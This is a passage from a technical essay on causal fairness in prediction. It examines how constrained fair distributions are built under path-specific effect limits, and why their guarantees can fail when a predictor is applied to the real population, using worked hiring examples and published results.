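The estimate reached zero without any change in the employer's behaviour because it combines altered models with outcomes recorded under p. It is therefore not the direct effect in p*. The triply robust estimator also uses the recorded outcomes and has a similar problem. The plug-in formula takes both the outcomes and the qualifications from the fitted models, so constraining its value does constrain the direct effect in p*. Nabi and Shpitser average over gender when they predict with the weighting estimator,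 so their predictions can still treat men and women alike, but the distribution behind those predictions need not be fair.

### Changing more factors brings p* closer

Nabi and colleagues proved that allowing more factors to change gives a p* at least as close to p, provided the limits on the effect stay the same. This holds because every distribution that was available before is still available, so the closest one cannot be farther from p.

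In the example with two levels of qualification, suppose p(m | a) can change as well as the employer's decisions. The closest p* then raises the share of highly qualified men from 50% to about 51%, and the KL divergence falls by about 2%. Raising this share reduces the direct effect because the effect is an average over men's qualifications, and in p* the employer favours women at the high level. So a small part of the effect disappears because the distribution of men's qualifications has changed, not because the employer treats anybody better.

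The simulation agrees with the theorem, since the triply robust estimator constrains the most factors and gives the smallest distance. The theorem does not rank the other three estimators, because none of them constrains all the factors that another does. The theorem also assumes that every p* must satisfy the same limit, which is not quite true here if the weighting formulas measure something other than the direct effect in p*.

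### Turning the unfair effect into one coefficient

Except in easy cases, constrained maximum likelihood is hard to compute because the constraint is usually a complicated function of many parameters. Nabi and colleagues warn that the software does not always find a good solution. Zhang and colleagues have an easier problem because they change only p(y | a, m, c) and minimise squared distance instead of KL divergence. This gives a quadratic program, which computers can solve reliably.

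Nabi and colleagues instead rewrite the outcome model so that the unfair effect becomes a single coefficient. For the three-variable graph, with a = 0 for men and a = 1 for women, it becomes

E[Y | a, m] = f(a, m) − Σₖ f(a, k) p(k | a' = 0) + w₀ + wₐa,

where f(a, m) = E[Y | a, m] − E[Y | a, m = 0], and k runs over the levels of qualification.

The first two terms are the difference between the outcome at level m and the group's average, calculated with men's qualifications. The last two terms are that average. In the example, the observed averages are 50% for men and 40% for women, so w₀ is 0.5 and wₐ, the natural direct effect, is −0.1. The observed hiring rate for highly qualified women is 60%, which is the 40% average plus a deviation of 20 points. The modeller sets wₐ to zero and fits everything else by ordinary maximum likelihood, which produces the p* in the table of hiring rates.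 The theorem covers any identified path-specific effect that includes the direct path, for a binary sensitive attribute.

On the same simulated data, the standard method with the plug-in estimator reached a KL divergence of 7.321 with a direct effect of 0.05, while the rewritten model reached 7.220 with a direct effect of zero. These divergences are larger than those in the previous table because they include p(c); even the unconstrained model scored 6.997. Removing the effect completely is stricter than limiting it to 0.05, so the standard method should have reached a KL divergence at least as low as the rewritten model's. It probably stopped at a poor solution.

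Nabi and colleagues also let p(c) change, by giving each record its own probability instead of 1/n. With the original form of the constraint, this lowered the divergence to 7.181. Combining this change with the rewritten model gave 7.225, slightly worse than the rewritten model alone. Under the theorem, we would not expect this if both methods had found their best solutions, but the combined method alternates between two approximate steps, and its inventors call it "somewhat heuristic".

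### When the records do not determine the effect

The second step requires a formula for the unfair effect that uses only p, and some graphs have no such formula. Suppose ambition improves applicants' qualifications and also impresses interviewers, but the records don't include it. Two populations with different direct effects of gender could then produce the same records, so no amount of data would be enough to determine the true effect.

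Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser point out that assigning the exposure at random cannot rule out hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome, so the modeller has to rely on knowledge of the subject. Even when a common cause is recorded, identification requires further assumptions if the exposure influences that cause.

Path-specific effects can also be unidentified even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose race affects education, and education affects a loan decision both directly and through zip code. The modeller accepts the direct path but considers the path through zip code unfair. Calculating the unfair effect requires knowing what a person's education would be under one race for the path through zip code, and under the other race for the direct path. No records show both values for the same person. Researchers call a feature like education here a *recanting witness*.

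Nabi and Shpitser suggest three ways to proceed. The modeller can try to measure the hidden cause, or a good substitute for it. Failing that, they can limit an identified, broader effect that includes the unfair path. This works only if the broader effect is at least as large as the unfair one, for example because all its paths push in the same direction. If the unfair path lowers women's hiring rate by 10 points and another path raises it by 10, the combined effect is already zero, so limiting it leaves the unfair effect in place. The third option is to compute bounds, the smallest and largest effects compatible with the records.

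Zhang and colleagues handle the recanting witness by removing arrows into the decision until the remaining effect is identified, and then building the fair data from the simpler graph. They argue that data owners may want to prevent discrimination even if they cannot measure it. Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success", because making data fair under a graph known to be wrong gives no assurance of fairness in the real world.

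The objection rules out using the altered graph to measure discrimination, but it is weaker against using the graph to choose a decision rule. If a bank's new rule ignores zip code, then zip code no longer affects the bank's decisions, even if it did before. Zhang, Wu and Wu later proved a version of this in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*. The rule they obtain after removing arrows also keeps the unfair effect within the limit in the original graph. Their proof assumes no hidden common causes, so it does not cover the cases with hidden causes that Nabi and Shpitser discuss.

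Even so, Zhang and colleagues called their old method "workable but crude" and switched to bounds. They replace the part of the formula that nobody can compute with its largest and smallest possible values, and require the upper bound to stay below the limit. Because the rule from the altered graph also meets this requirement, the new method never has to change the data more than the old one did.

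The bounds are more useful for some data than for others. Zhang and colleagues tried several features in turn as the unfair mediator between sex and income in census records. For the type of employer, the effect lay between −0.014 and 0.016, which rules out an effect against women above the limit of 0.05. For education, it lay between −0.114 and 0.361, a range too wide to show whether the effect exceeds the limit.

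Statisticians have also derived bounds for the natural direct effect. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes bounds that assume only that treatment is independent of people's potential outcomes, as in a randomised trial. These bounds sometimes exclude zero, which shows that a direct effect exists even though its exact size is unknown. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) extends such bounds to mediators and outcomes with more than two values. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a general method for bounding path-specific and counterfactual effects more tightly than earlier methods did.

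### When the outcome model is wrong

Even when an effect is identified, its estimate can be wrong if the modeller fits the wrong kind of model. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser simulated 1,000 samples of 600 people and left an interaction between the exposure and the mediator out of the outcome model. On average, the plug-in and mixed estimates were off by 0.50, while the weighting and triply robust estimates were off by less than 0.005.

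In prediction, practitioners usually choose an outcome model for its accuracy on new data, but the most accurate model available may still be misspecified. Nabi and Shpitser illustrated the danger with 4,000 simulated records whose direct effect was about 3.01. With a deliberately misspecified outcome model, the plug-in estimate was 2.7. They then refitted the model under the constraint that the effect lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the new plug-in estimate fell within that range. However, the triply robust estimator gave 3.07 when they applied it to the constrained models. They concluded that the constrained results could not be trusted, and that modellers who select the outcome model for accuracy should use the weighting or triply robust estimator.

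The figure of 3.07 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the triply robust estimator recovers the effect in the observed data whenever the models of A and M are correct, whatever outcome model it uses. Both models were correct in this simulation, and the constraint did not alter them because the wrong outcome model had no interaction between A and M. The estimator would therefore have returned about 3 even with a correctly specified outcome model whose direct effect had been removed. It measured the discrimination in p, which no constraint on a model can change, rather than the discrimination left in p*.

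In the simulation, a wrong outcome model estimates the observed effect as 2.7 instead of 3.01. A p* built on such a model can satisfy the limit exactly and still incorrectly represent how outcomes depend on people's features.

The recommended remedy also has a problem. If the models of A and M are correct, the triply robust estimate stays near 3 however much the optimiser changes the outcome model. The optimiser can therefore bring the estimate below 0.5 only by making at least one of those two models wrong, but the estimator is protected against a wrong outcome model only when both are correct.

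## Why the fairness guarantee fails for people from the observed population

Researchers usually test a fair predictor on people from the same distribution as its training data. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) calls a shared distribution a strong assumption and warns that fairness guarantees can fail without it. Applying a predictor built for the fair distribution p* to people from the observed distribution p violates this assumption by design.

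### A worked example

Suppose job applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. M is 1 for applicants with a degree and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 if the employer hires the applicant. In the observed distribution,

P(M = 1 | A = 0) = 0.8 and P(M = 1 | A = 1) = 0.4,

P(Y = 1 | A, M) = 0.2 + 0.5M − 0.1A.

The employer hires 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. Ten points of this gap come from the employer's direct reaction to group membership. The other 20 come from degrees, which raise the chance of being hired by 50 points and are 40 points less common in group 1. We assume both parts are unfair, the second perhaps because group 1 had worse schools.

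For p*, take a distribution in which 60% of each group have a degree and the employer hires with probability 0.15 + 0.5M. These numbers are convenient to work with, but this p* is not the closest fair distribution to p by KL divergence. The modeller then uses the hiring rule of p* to make predictions for real applicants:

| | Share with a degree | Hiring rate with a degree | Hiring rate without | Average |
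|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 in p | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Group 1 in p | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Either group in p* | 60% | 65% | 15% | 45% |
| Predictions for real group 0 | 80% | 65% | 15% | 55% |
| Predictions for real group 1 | 40% | 65% | 15% | 35% |

In p*, the predictor gives both groups the same average prediction, but among real applicants a gap of 20 points remains. The predictor ignores A, so it removes the ten points of direct discrimination, and this part of the guarantee holds in any population. The remaining gap comes from degrees, which are equally common in both groups in p* but not among real applicants.

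### How large the gap can become

Write h(a, m) for the prediction given to someone in group a with mediator value m. When we go from p* to p, the average prediction for group a changes by

Σₘ h(a, m) [ p(m | a) − p*(m | a) ].

The terms in brackets add up to zero because each distribution sums to one. Subtracting the lowest prediction from every h(a, m) therefore leaves the sum unchanged. The shifted predictions lie between 0 and r, where r is the difference between the highest and lowest predictions. The sum is therefore at most r times the total of the positive brackets, and at least the negative of that amount.

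The total of the positive brackets is the *total variation distance* between p(m | a) and p*(m | a), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If TV₀ and TV₁ are the distances for the two groups, the gap between the groups can differ between p and p* by at most

r (TV₀ + TV₁).

In the example, r is 0.5 and each distance is 0.2, so the bound is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20, which equals the actual gap. If there are features besides M, the same derivation works with m standing for M and the other features together.

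The example reaches the bound because the share of people with degrees shifts in opposite directions in the two groups. It is higher in the real population p than in p* for group 0, and lower for group 1. If it were 20 points higher in p for both groups, the bound would still be 0.20, but the gap would not change.

Choosing a different p* in which both groups have degrees at the same rate would not help. The predictor gives 50 points more to applicants with a degree, and the two groups of real applicants differ by 40 percentage points in how often they have one. The gap between the groups is therefore 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, whatever rate p* assigns to both.

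If the features in p* are close in KL divergence to those in p for each group, the gap cannot grow much. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in natural logarithms. For degrees in the example, D is 0.092 in group 0 and 0.081 in group 1, which gives a bound of 0.21 on the gap.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived a related bound for yes-or-no decisions under covariate shift. In their bound, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates grows by at most

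Σₐ √( βₐ (1 − βₐ) Var(wₐ) ),

where βₐ is the share of group a accepted in the source, and Var(wₐ) is the variance in the source of that group's importance weights. A group's acceptance rate is most sensitive to the shift when βₐ is near one half.

Suppose the employer accepts each applicant with the predicted probability. With p* as the source and p as the target, the formula gives a bound of 0.41, about twice the actual gap. The bound is loose because it uses the variance of a yes-or-no decision, which is larger than the variance of the predictions. If the employer instead accepts everyone with a prediction above 50%, which means everyone with a degree, both bounds are 0.40. The actual gap is also 0.40, double the gap under the first rule, because 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have degrees.

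Chen and colleagues tested their covariate shift bound on real data. They took classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 in one American state, applied them in another, and measured the gap between men and women. The bound on this gap was useful for only some of the decision thresholds they tried.

### Which factors differ between p and p*

The formula for an unfair effect, or for a gap between groups, averages predictions over some factors of the feature distribution. If p and p* agree on those factors, the guarantee also holds for real applicants. Whether they agree depends on what the modeller changed to build p*.

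If the modeller changes only the outcome factor, p(y | a, m), new applicants' features already follow the distribution that p* assumes. In the example, this change would be enough if only the employer's direct reaction counted as unfair. The modeller could remove that reaction by changing the hiring rule to 0.15 + 0.5M and leave the distribution of degrees alone. The predictor is the same as before, but its guarantee now covers only the direct effect, which is zero in both distributions. The 20-point gap is also present in both, and the modeller has accepted it as legitimate.

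Nabi and Shpitser built their reoffending predictor with constrained BART. They treated race as if it had been randomly assigned, so they did not need to model it, and they constrained only the outcome model. New defendants therefore need no adjustment, and the limit on the direct effect of race applies to them too, provided the causal graph and the estimate are right.

If the modeller changes only the mediator factor, p(m | a), the result is covariate shift in the strict sense. Suppose the employer ignored group membership and hired everybody with probability 0.2 + 0.5M. The two groups' average hiring probabilities would be 60% and 40% in the observed population, and both would be 50% under a p* in which 60% of each group had degrees. But p* would have the same hiring rule as p, so a correct model of p* would also be correct for p. Applied to real applicants, the model trained on p* would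 predict averages of 60% and 40%, making it as accurate as an ordinary predictor and just as unfair.

This can happen with the inverse probability weighting estimator, because it constrains only the models of A and M. If the modeller then predicted from each applicant's own A and M, the constraint would have no effect on the predictions. Nabi and Shpitser avoid this by averaging over A and M instead of using their recorded values.

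Both factors change in the worked example, as they usually do with the plug-in and triply robust estimators. Covariate shift is then only an analogy, because the relation of outcome to features also differs. Freeing more factors can bring p* closer to p, as Nabi and colleagues proved, but the two distributions then share fewer factors, so fewer guarantees carry over without further work.

### Fairness and accuracy fail for different reasons

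The gap between groups depends only on the predictor and the features of the people it is applied to, not on their actual outcomes. An employer can therefore measure the 20-point gap as soon as the applications arrive, before anyone knows who will do well in the job.

Accuracy depends on p(y | a, m) too. In the worked example, the predictions are exactly right under p*. For real applicants, they are 5 points below the actual hiring rate in group 0 and 5 points above it in group 1, at both levels of education. Whether this is an error depends on whether the employer's real decisions, which are discriminatory, are the right standard.

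Some fairness criteria compare error rates, which also depend on outcomes. *Equal opportunity*, which Chen and colleagues also study, requires a classifier to accept the same share of people with a positive outcome in each group. Suppose again that the classifier accepts everybody with a degree. In p*, it accepts 87% of the people hired in each group, but in p it accepts 93% of them in group 0 and 80% in group 1. This difference comes partly from the share of people with degrees and partly from the hiring rule, so an employer cannot measure it from applications alone.

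### Why importance weights do not restore the guarantee

Since the problem resembles covariate shift, the obvious remedy is importance weighting. The modeller could weight the data in either direction.

One option is to weight data from p* so that it resembles p. Importance weights are usually used this way, to make a predictor accurate for the people it will be used on. If the model is correct, weighting by the features leaves the predictor at 0.15 + 0.5M and the gap at 20 points. If the weights also correct the difference in outcomes, the weighted data match the observed data. A model trained on them learns the employer's original rule, 0.2 + 0.5M − 0.1A, which brings back the original discrimination and returns the gap to 30 points.

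The other option is to weight records from p so that they resemble p*. In group 0, people with a degree get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and people without one get 0.4/0.2 = 2. In group 1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.67. In the weighted population, 60% of each group have a degree, and the average prediction is 45% for both groups. But the weights only change how the predictions are averaged. An applicant in group 0 without a degree counts twice in the average but still receives a prediction of 15%.

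Using weights in training can change a model's predictions, though in the example the benefit is small. Without weights, a model that ignores A and is trained on the observed records predicts 66.7% for applicants with a degree and 12.5% for those without, because having a degree is partly a proxy for belonging to group 0. The gap between groups is 21.7 points. With weights towards p*, group and degree are unrelated in the training data, so the model predicts 65% and 15%, and the gap falls to 20 points. Weighting stops the direct discrimination from acting through degrees, but a gap remains because weighting cannot change how many real applicants in each group have one.

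An older technique, *reweighing*, gives each record a weight based on its group and outcome, so that the weighted data have the same hiring rate in every group. In the example, a model trained on such data with both A and M as features predicts 45% on average for each group in the weighted data. For real applicants, the averages are 47% for group 0 and 40% for group 1. This 7-point gap remains because the weights also change the share of applicants with degrees, from 80% to 75% in group 0 and from 40% to 49% in group 1. Reweighing narrows the gap, but the model now treats applicants with a degree unequally, predicting 56% for those in group 0 and 74% for those in group 1.

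*Causal Fairness Analysis* reports a similar pattern in the Broward County reoffending data. Reweighing made the gap between racial groups much smaller but did not bring the causal effects behind it to zero. This can happen because effects with opposite signs can cancel in the total. The paper also proves that in linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate predictor with no gap almost never has direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero.

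### Repairing only the training data

Nabi and Shpitser's objection to repairing only the training data is too strong when applied to Zhang and colleagues' method, which they were criticizing. That method changes only the decisions, so the repaired records and the new applicants have the same distribution of features. The objection does apply to methods that repair the features.

Changing only the outcomes is still not enough, as the same researchers showed in a later paper. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, treat the whole effect of the sensitive attribute as discrimination. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that nothing in the model influences the attribute, so this effect equals the gap between groups. They proved that for the training records,

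gap in the predictions = gap in the labels + error bias,

where the labels are the recorded outcomes. To find the *error bias*, take the share of false positives in each group minus the share of false negatives, and then subtract one group's result from the other's.

The error bias can be large even when the labels are perfectly balanced. Suppose someone relabels the records in the example to give these hiring rates:

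| | With a degree | Without a degree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 55% | 5% | 45% |
| Group 1 | 75% | 25% | 45% |

A classifier that gives the more likely answer for each applicant accepts all applicants with a degree and only those, which is 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. In group 0, 36% of people are false positives and 1% are false negatives, a difference of 35 points. In group 1, the shares are 10% and 15%, a difference of −5 points. The error bias is therefore 40 points, which accounts for the whole gap between the groups. The repair was successful, but rounding the probabilities to yes or no reintroduced the discrimination. A model that reported the probabilities instead would have no gap.

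Zhang and colleagues extended the result from the training records to the population. If the repair changed only labels, then with high probability the gap for new people is at most the absolute value of the label gap plus the error bias, plus an allowance t for sampling error. With 10,000 records split evenly between two groups and 1,000 candidate classifiers, t must be about 0.085 for 95% confidence under their formula, which is more than the 0.05 they use as the threshold for discrimination.

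Their experiments turned out better than this worst case. They fitted a causal model to census records, treated it as the true population, and drew training sets from it. The gap in income between men and women was 0.13. They repaired each training set until its gap was 0.004 or less, trained a decision tree, and measured the gap in its predictions for the unrepaired population. One repair changed only labels. The other was the older method by Feldman and colleagues, which changes the features. These are averages over 100 training sets of each size:

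| Training records | Labels changed | Labels changed, error bias reduced | Features changed, error bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

Repairing the features left most of the original gap in the predictions, and more data did not reduce it, as expected if the cause is a mismatch between two populations rather than sampling error. Repairing the labels worked much better, but the gap fell below the threshold only after a further step reduced the error bias. That step flips some predictions at random, with a probability that depends on the person's group. Two applicants from the same group with identical features can therefore get different answers by chance, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

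*An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) also trained classifiers on data from which an earlier method had removed most of the discrimination. Of its four datasets, the one with the least discriminatory training data produced the most discriminatory classifiers. On two others, the classifiers were about as discriminatory as their training data. The paper concludes that discrimination in the classifiers is independent of discrimination in the data, but four datasets are too few to establish this. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for the error bias, is that classifiers inherit the gap in their labels and add an error bias that can be positive or negative.

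Other researchers alter the new instances as well. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) derives a random transformation of people's records. Its limit on discrimination applies to new people only if their records go through the same transformation and the training sample resembles the population. The method also limits how much the transformation may distort a record, and this limit holds for any population because it applies to each record separately.

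## Averaging over the features that differ between the two distributions

Nabi and Shpitser deal with the mismatch by predicting only from features that have the same distribution in p and p*. They call this set of features W. For each new instance they keep the person's values for W and discard the rest. They then average over the values that the discarded features might take in p*:

E*[Y | W] = Σᵣ E*[Y | W, r] p*(r | W),

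where r runs over the combinations of discarded features, and E* is an average under p*. They average because there is no unique way to say which values a particular person's features would have had in the fair world.

In the hiring example, the two groups are equally large in p and p*, but degrees are distributed differently, so W contains only A. Averaging over degrees in p* gives a prediction of 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 15% = 45% for everybody. This removes the 20-point gap between real applicants, but it also discards all the information in M.

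The gap disappears because W has the same distribution in both populations. If W includes A, the average prediction for real members of group a is

Σ_w p(w | a) E*[Y | w] = Σ_w p*(w | a) E*[Y | w] = E*[Y | a],

which is the group's average outcome in the fair world.

### Which features each estimator keeps

In practice, Nabi and Shpitser choose W by looking at the estimator of the unfair effect. A feature belongs to W if the estimator does not use a model of it. For the direct effect of A in the graph with baseline features C, this rule gives:

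- **Plug-in estimator:** it models M and Y, so W contains A and C.
- **Mixed estimator:** it models A and Y, so W contains M and C.
- **Inverse probability weighting and the triply robust estimator:** both model A and M, so W contains only C.

With the plug-in estimator, the predictor uses the sensitive attribute and ignores the qualifications. This is harmless in the hiring example, where both groups have the same average in p*. But suppose only the employer's direct reaction to group membership is unfair, and p* keeps the real shares of degrees, 80% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. The averaged prediction is 55% for everyone in group 0 and 35% for everyone in group 1, so an applicant from group 1 with a degree gets a lower prediction than an applicant from group 0 without one.

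In p*, this 20-point gap arises entirely through degrees, which the modeller has accepted as a fair path. But the predictor does not use degrees, so changing an applicant's group while keeping her degree the same would change her prediction by 20 points. Averaging therefore preserves the gap between group averages in p* but makes all of it a direct effect of group.

### Results on real data

Nabi and Shpitser tested their approach on the Broward County reoffending data and on American census records. In both cases, they measured the unfair effect as an odds ratio and constrained it to between 0.95 and 1.05.

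| | Reoffending | Income above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | Race | Sex |
| Unfair effect before the constraint | 1.3 | 3.16 |
| Features used by the constrained predictor | All | Sex, age, nationality |
| Accuracy without the constraint | 67.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the constraint | 66.4% | 72% |
| Accuracy with the sensitive attribute dropped | 64.0% | 82% |

For reoffending, W contains every feature, so no features are left to average over. Dropping race reduced accuracy more than the constraint did. A model without race has no direct effect of race, so it satisfies the constraint. The best constrained model should therefore fit the data at least as well as a model without race.

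The Broward County records also contain scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not use race, but Nabi and Shpitser estimated a direct effect of race on the score, with an odds ratio of 2.1, and concluded that the tool was severely discriminatory. Their graph contained only race, age, gender and prior convictions. COMPAS also uses family history and social status, so an effect that looks direct in this graph may occur through those features. Someone would then have to judge whether those paths are fair.

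In the census data, the unfair effect combined the direct effect of sex on income with the effect through marital status. The constrained predictor averaged over marital status, education, occupation, type of employer and working hours, which left only sex, age and nationality as inputs. Nabi and Shpitser imagined a bank using such a predictor to find reliable borrowers. The bank would ignore an applicant's job and education but could still take her sex into account.

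The predictor's 72% accuracy is low. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted a low income would be right more often.

Averaging alone accounts for at most 6 of the 10 points lost, because the true E[Y | W], rounded to yes or no, would be right at least as often as any constant answer, whatever W contained. The remaining 4 or more must come from the difference between p and p*, or from models that fit badly. Poor fit is plausible because the modellers used linear regression even for features such as marital status.

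Both accuracy figures also compare predictions with people's actual incomes, which discrimination may have lowered. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from corrections the modeller wanted, but the records cannot show how much.

A later experiment suggests that limiting the unfair effect need not lower accuracy by ten points. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) put the same kind of limit on a neural network that used all of each person's features. On the census data, its accuracy was 81.2%, against 83.2% without the limit, and the average unfair effect in the test data was close to zero. They still object to the limit, because a zero average can hide large effects in opposite directions on different people. Averaging over features avoids some of these differences, but only by giving many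 people the same prediction.

### A closer fair world can give worse predictions

Nabi and Shpitser recognised that a smaller W leaves more factors free to change, which can bring p* closer to p, but gives the predictor less information about each person. They left a principled way of choosing W to future work.

Nabi and colleagues' simulation comparing the four estimators shows how large the trade-off can be. The last column below is the lowest squared error that any predictor could reach with the features in W. It is not from their paper but was calculated from their description of how they generated the data.

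| Estimator | Features kept (W) | KL divergence of p* from p | Squared error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | A, M, C | 0 | 1.002 | 1.0 |
| Plug-in | A, C | 0.395 | 3.459 | 3.0 |
| Inverse probability weighting | C | 0.101 | 5.009 | 5.9 |
| Mixed | M, C | 0.240 | 2.795 | 2.7 |
| Triply robust | C | 0.082 | 4.867 | 5.9 |

The triply robust estimator gives the p* closest to p, yet its error is much larger than that of the mixed estimator. The expected squared error of an averaged prediction has two parts:

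E[(Y − E*[Y | W])²] = E[Var(Y | W)] + E[(E[Y | W] − E*[Y | W])²].

The first part is the variation in outcomes among people with the same W, and it depends only on which features the predictor keeps. The second part is the error from using p* instead of p, and it tends to be small when the two distributions are close. The triply robust estimator does well on the second part but discards both A and M, which makes the first part large. For the plug-in estimator, discarding M accounts for about 2.0 points of the 2.5-point increase in error.

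Two of the published errors are too low, because no predictor that uses only C should have an error below 5.9 on these data. The simulation must therefore differ in some way from its description. An error of 5.9 or more would make the triply robust estimator's disadvantage even larger.

Nabi and colleagues argue that a p* closer to p should give better predictions if the model is correct. The formula shows that the predictor must also keep the same features, because accuracy can fall when a closer p* comes with a smaller W.

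### The batch method

Nabi and colleagues call the averaging inefficient and propose to avoid it. Their *batch method* applies when the modeller already has the features of the people awaiting a prediction. It treats their outcomes as missing data and fits one model to the old and new records together. The likelihood is

Πᵢ p(cᵢ, aᵢ, mᵢ) p(yᵢ | cᵢ, aᵢ, mᵢ)^Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is 1 if the outcome of person i is known and 0 if it is not. A new applicant thus contributes her features but no outcome. The modeller maximises this likelihood under the fairness constraint and then predicts each missing outcome. If applicants arrive one at a time, the modeller has to refit the model for each.

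The method assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*. Nabi and colleagues specifically assume that the old and new records come from the same distribution. Hiring may violate this assumption, because an employer knows the job performance only of the applicants it hired, who are not typical of all applicants. The method can allow for such selection if it depended only on recorded features. If interviewers also reacted to something unrecorded, the modeller also needs to model why outcomes are missing.

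The gain in accuracy comes with a *hybrid likelihood*, the earlier variant in which record i has its own weight pᵢ instead of 1/n. The constraint becomes

Σᵢ pᵢ g(cᵢ) = 0,

where g(c) is the direct effect among people with baseline features c. The best weights have the form

pᵢ = (1/n) · 1/(1 + λg(cᵢ)),

where λ is a number chosen so that the constraint holds. The predictor then uses all of a person's features.

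In the simulation, this reduced the squared error from 3.497 with the standard method to 1.166, compared with 0.999 for a model without any constraint. Rewriting the outcome model so that the effect is a single coefficient reduced the error only to 3.377 when the predictor still averaged over features. Combining the rewritten model with the weights gave an error of 1.569. In another simulation, with two mediators and an unfair effect of 2.39, the hybrid method reduced the error from 2.484 to 1.131.

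The constrained predictor is nearly as accurate as the unfair one, which seems almost too good. Adding the new people to the likelihood cannot by itself make their features fair, because they come from p, like the old records, and in a large sample they hardly change the estimate of p or p*. The outcome depends on whether the constraint also holds for the new people, who count equally here but are weighted by pᵢ in the hybrid method.

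The weights can hide an unfair effect. Suppose a model scores women 6 points lower than comparable men among young applicants and 2 points higher among older ones. Half the applicants are young, so the average effect is −2 points. With λ = −1/6, the formula reduces the total weight of young applicants to 25%, and the weighted effect becomes 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0. The constraint holds, but the model has not changed, and the average effect among real applicants is still −2 points.

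In the simulation, the hybrid method changes the outcome model as well as the weights, so some of the effect may really disappear. Nabi and colleagues report only the effect in p*, which is 0.02, but the published errors are enough to calculate how much of the effect must remain for real people.

Let d be the difference between the constrained prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same features. The outcomes contain random noise with variance 1, so the squared error is 1 + E[d²]. For the hybrid method, E[d²] is therefore about 0.17. Changing the predictions by d changes the direct effect among real people by E[dv], where v is the factor by which inverse probability weighting multiplies each person's outcome. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

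|E[dv]| ≤ √(E[d²] E[v²]).

E[v²] is about 5.2, based on the published description of the data, so the hybrid method can have reduced the direct effect by at most √(0.17 × 5.2) = 0.94. The effect started at 2.19, so at least 1.2 remains when every new person counts equally. The same calculation for the combined method leaves at least 0.4. Both remaining effects are far outside the limits of −0.05 and 0.05.

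This calculation assumes that the description of the data is accurate and that the published error weights all records equally. If so, the batch method's guarantee does not hold for the people it makes predictions about. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from leaving unfairness in place.

The same inequality gives a minimum error for any predictor whose direct effect among real people is within the limits. E[d²] must be at least 2.14²/5.2 = 0.88, so the squared error must be at least about 1.9. A predictor can reach this minimum by changing each prediction in proportion to v. This error is well above the hybrid method's 1.166 but well below the standard method's 3.497, so averaging loses more accuracy than removing the direct effect requires. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, later derived general formulas for the most accurate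 predictor under such constraints, which they describe as adjustments to the unconstrained one.

### Features further down an unfair path

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, think that the reason for averaging also applies to features whose own factor the modeller left alone. Suppose gender affects years of work experience (M), because women do more of the childcare. Experience in turn affects the score on a professional test (L), and all three affect hiring. The modeller regards the direct path and every path through experience as unfair. In a linear model, the unfair effect is

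α + β(γ + δε),

where α is the direct effect of gender on hiring, β is the effect of gender on experience, γ is the effect of experience on hiring, δ is the effect of experience on the test score, and ε is the effect of the test score on hiring.

A modeller can make this effect zero by setting α and β to zero. Although δ, the relation between experience and the test score, does not change, a predictor that uses applicants' real scores still passes on the disadvantage from the unfair path. If women lose two years of experience on average and each year adds three points to the score, the unfair path lowers women's real scores by six points on average. Chiappa and Gillam conclude that the modeller must average over every feature downstream of the sensitive attribute on an unfair path.

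The objection is correct, but it applies to the shortcut for choosing W rather than to the definition, which requires W to have the same distribution in p and p*. If women have more experience in p* and experience raises test scores, women's scores are also higher in p*, even though p(l | a, m) is unchanged, so the test score does not belong in W. In the census experiment, Nabi and Shpitser did average over education and occupation, which lie downstream of marital status.

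The mixed estimator has a similar problem in the three-variable graph. It keeps p(m | a, c) fixed but changes p(a | c). If p* contains fewer women of a given age, and women of that age have fewer degrees, then degrees are more common in p* than in p. The distribution of M therefore differs between the two, although the rule puts M in W. The mixed estimator has the lowest error of the four constrained versions because it keeps M. Even if the distributions matched, keeping M would be acceptable only when the path through M is fair.

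### Is the loss of information unavoidable?

Applying the objection consistently means discarding even more features. In the census data, sex directly or indirectly affects almost everything that distinguishes one applicant from another. Chiappa and Gillam consider this a serious weakness and prefer to correct the affected features instead of averaging over them.

Nabi and Shpitser anticipated the complaint that they ignore known information, and called this "unavoidable" in fair prediction. A predictor that makes the best use of all the information reproduces the discrimination in the data, so a fair predictor cannot make full use of that information.

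This argument shows that some of the information in M must be discarded, but not that all of it must. In the hiring example, degrees show both that group 0 has more of them than group 1 and which applicants within each group have one. Only the difference between the groups comes from the sensitive attribute. The earlier relabelled hiring rates had the same average in both groups, yet a degree still raised every applicant's chances by 50 percentage points. A predictor that output these rates would have no gap between the groups and would still distinguish between applicants within each group.

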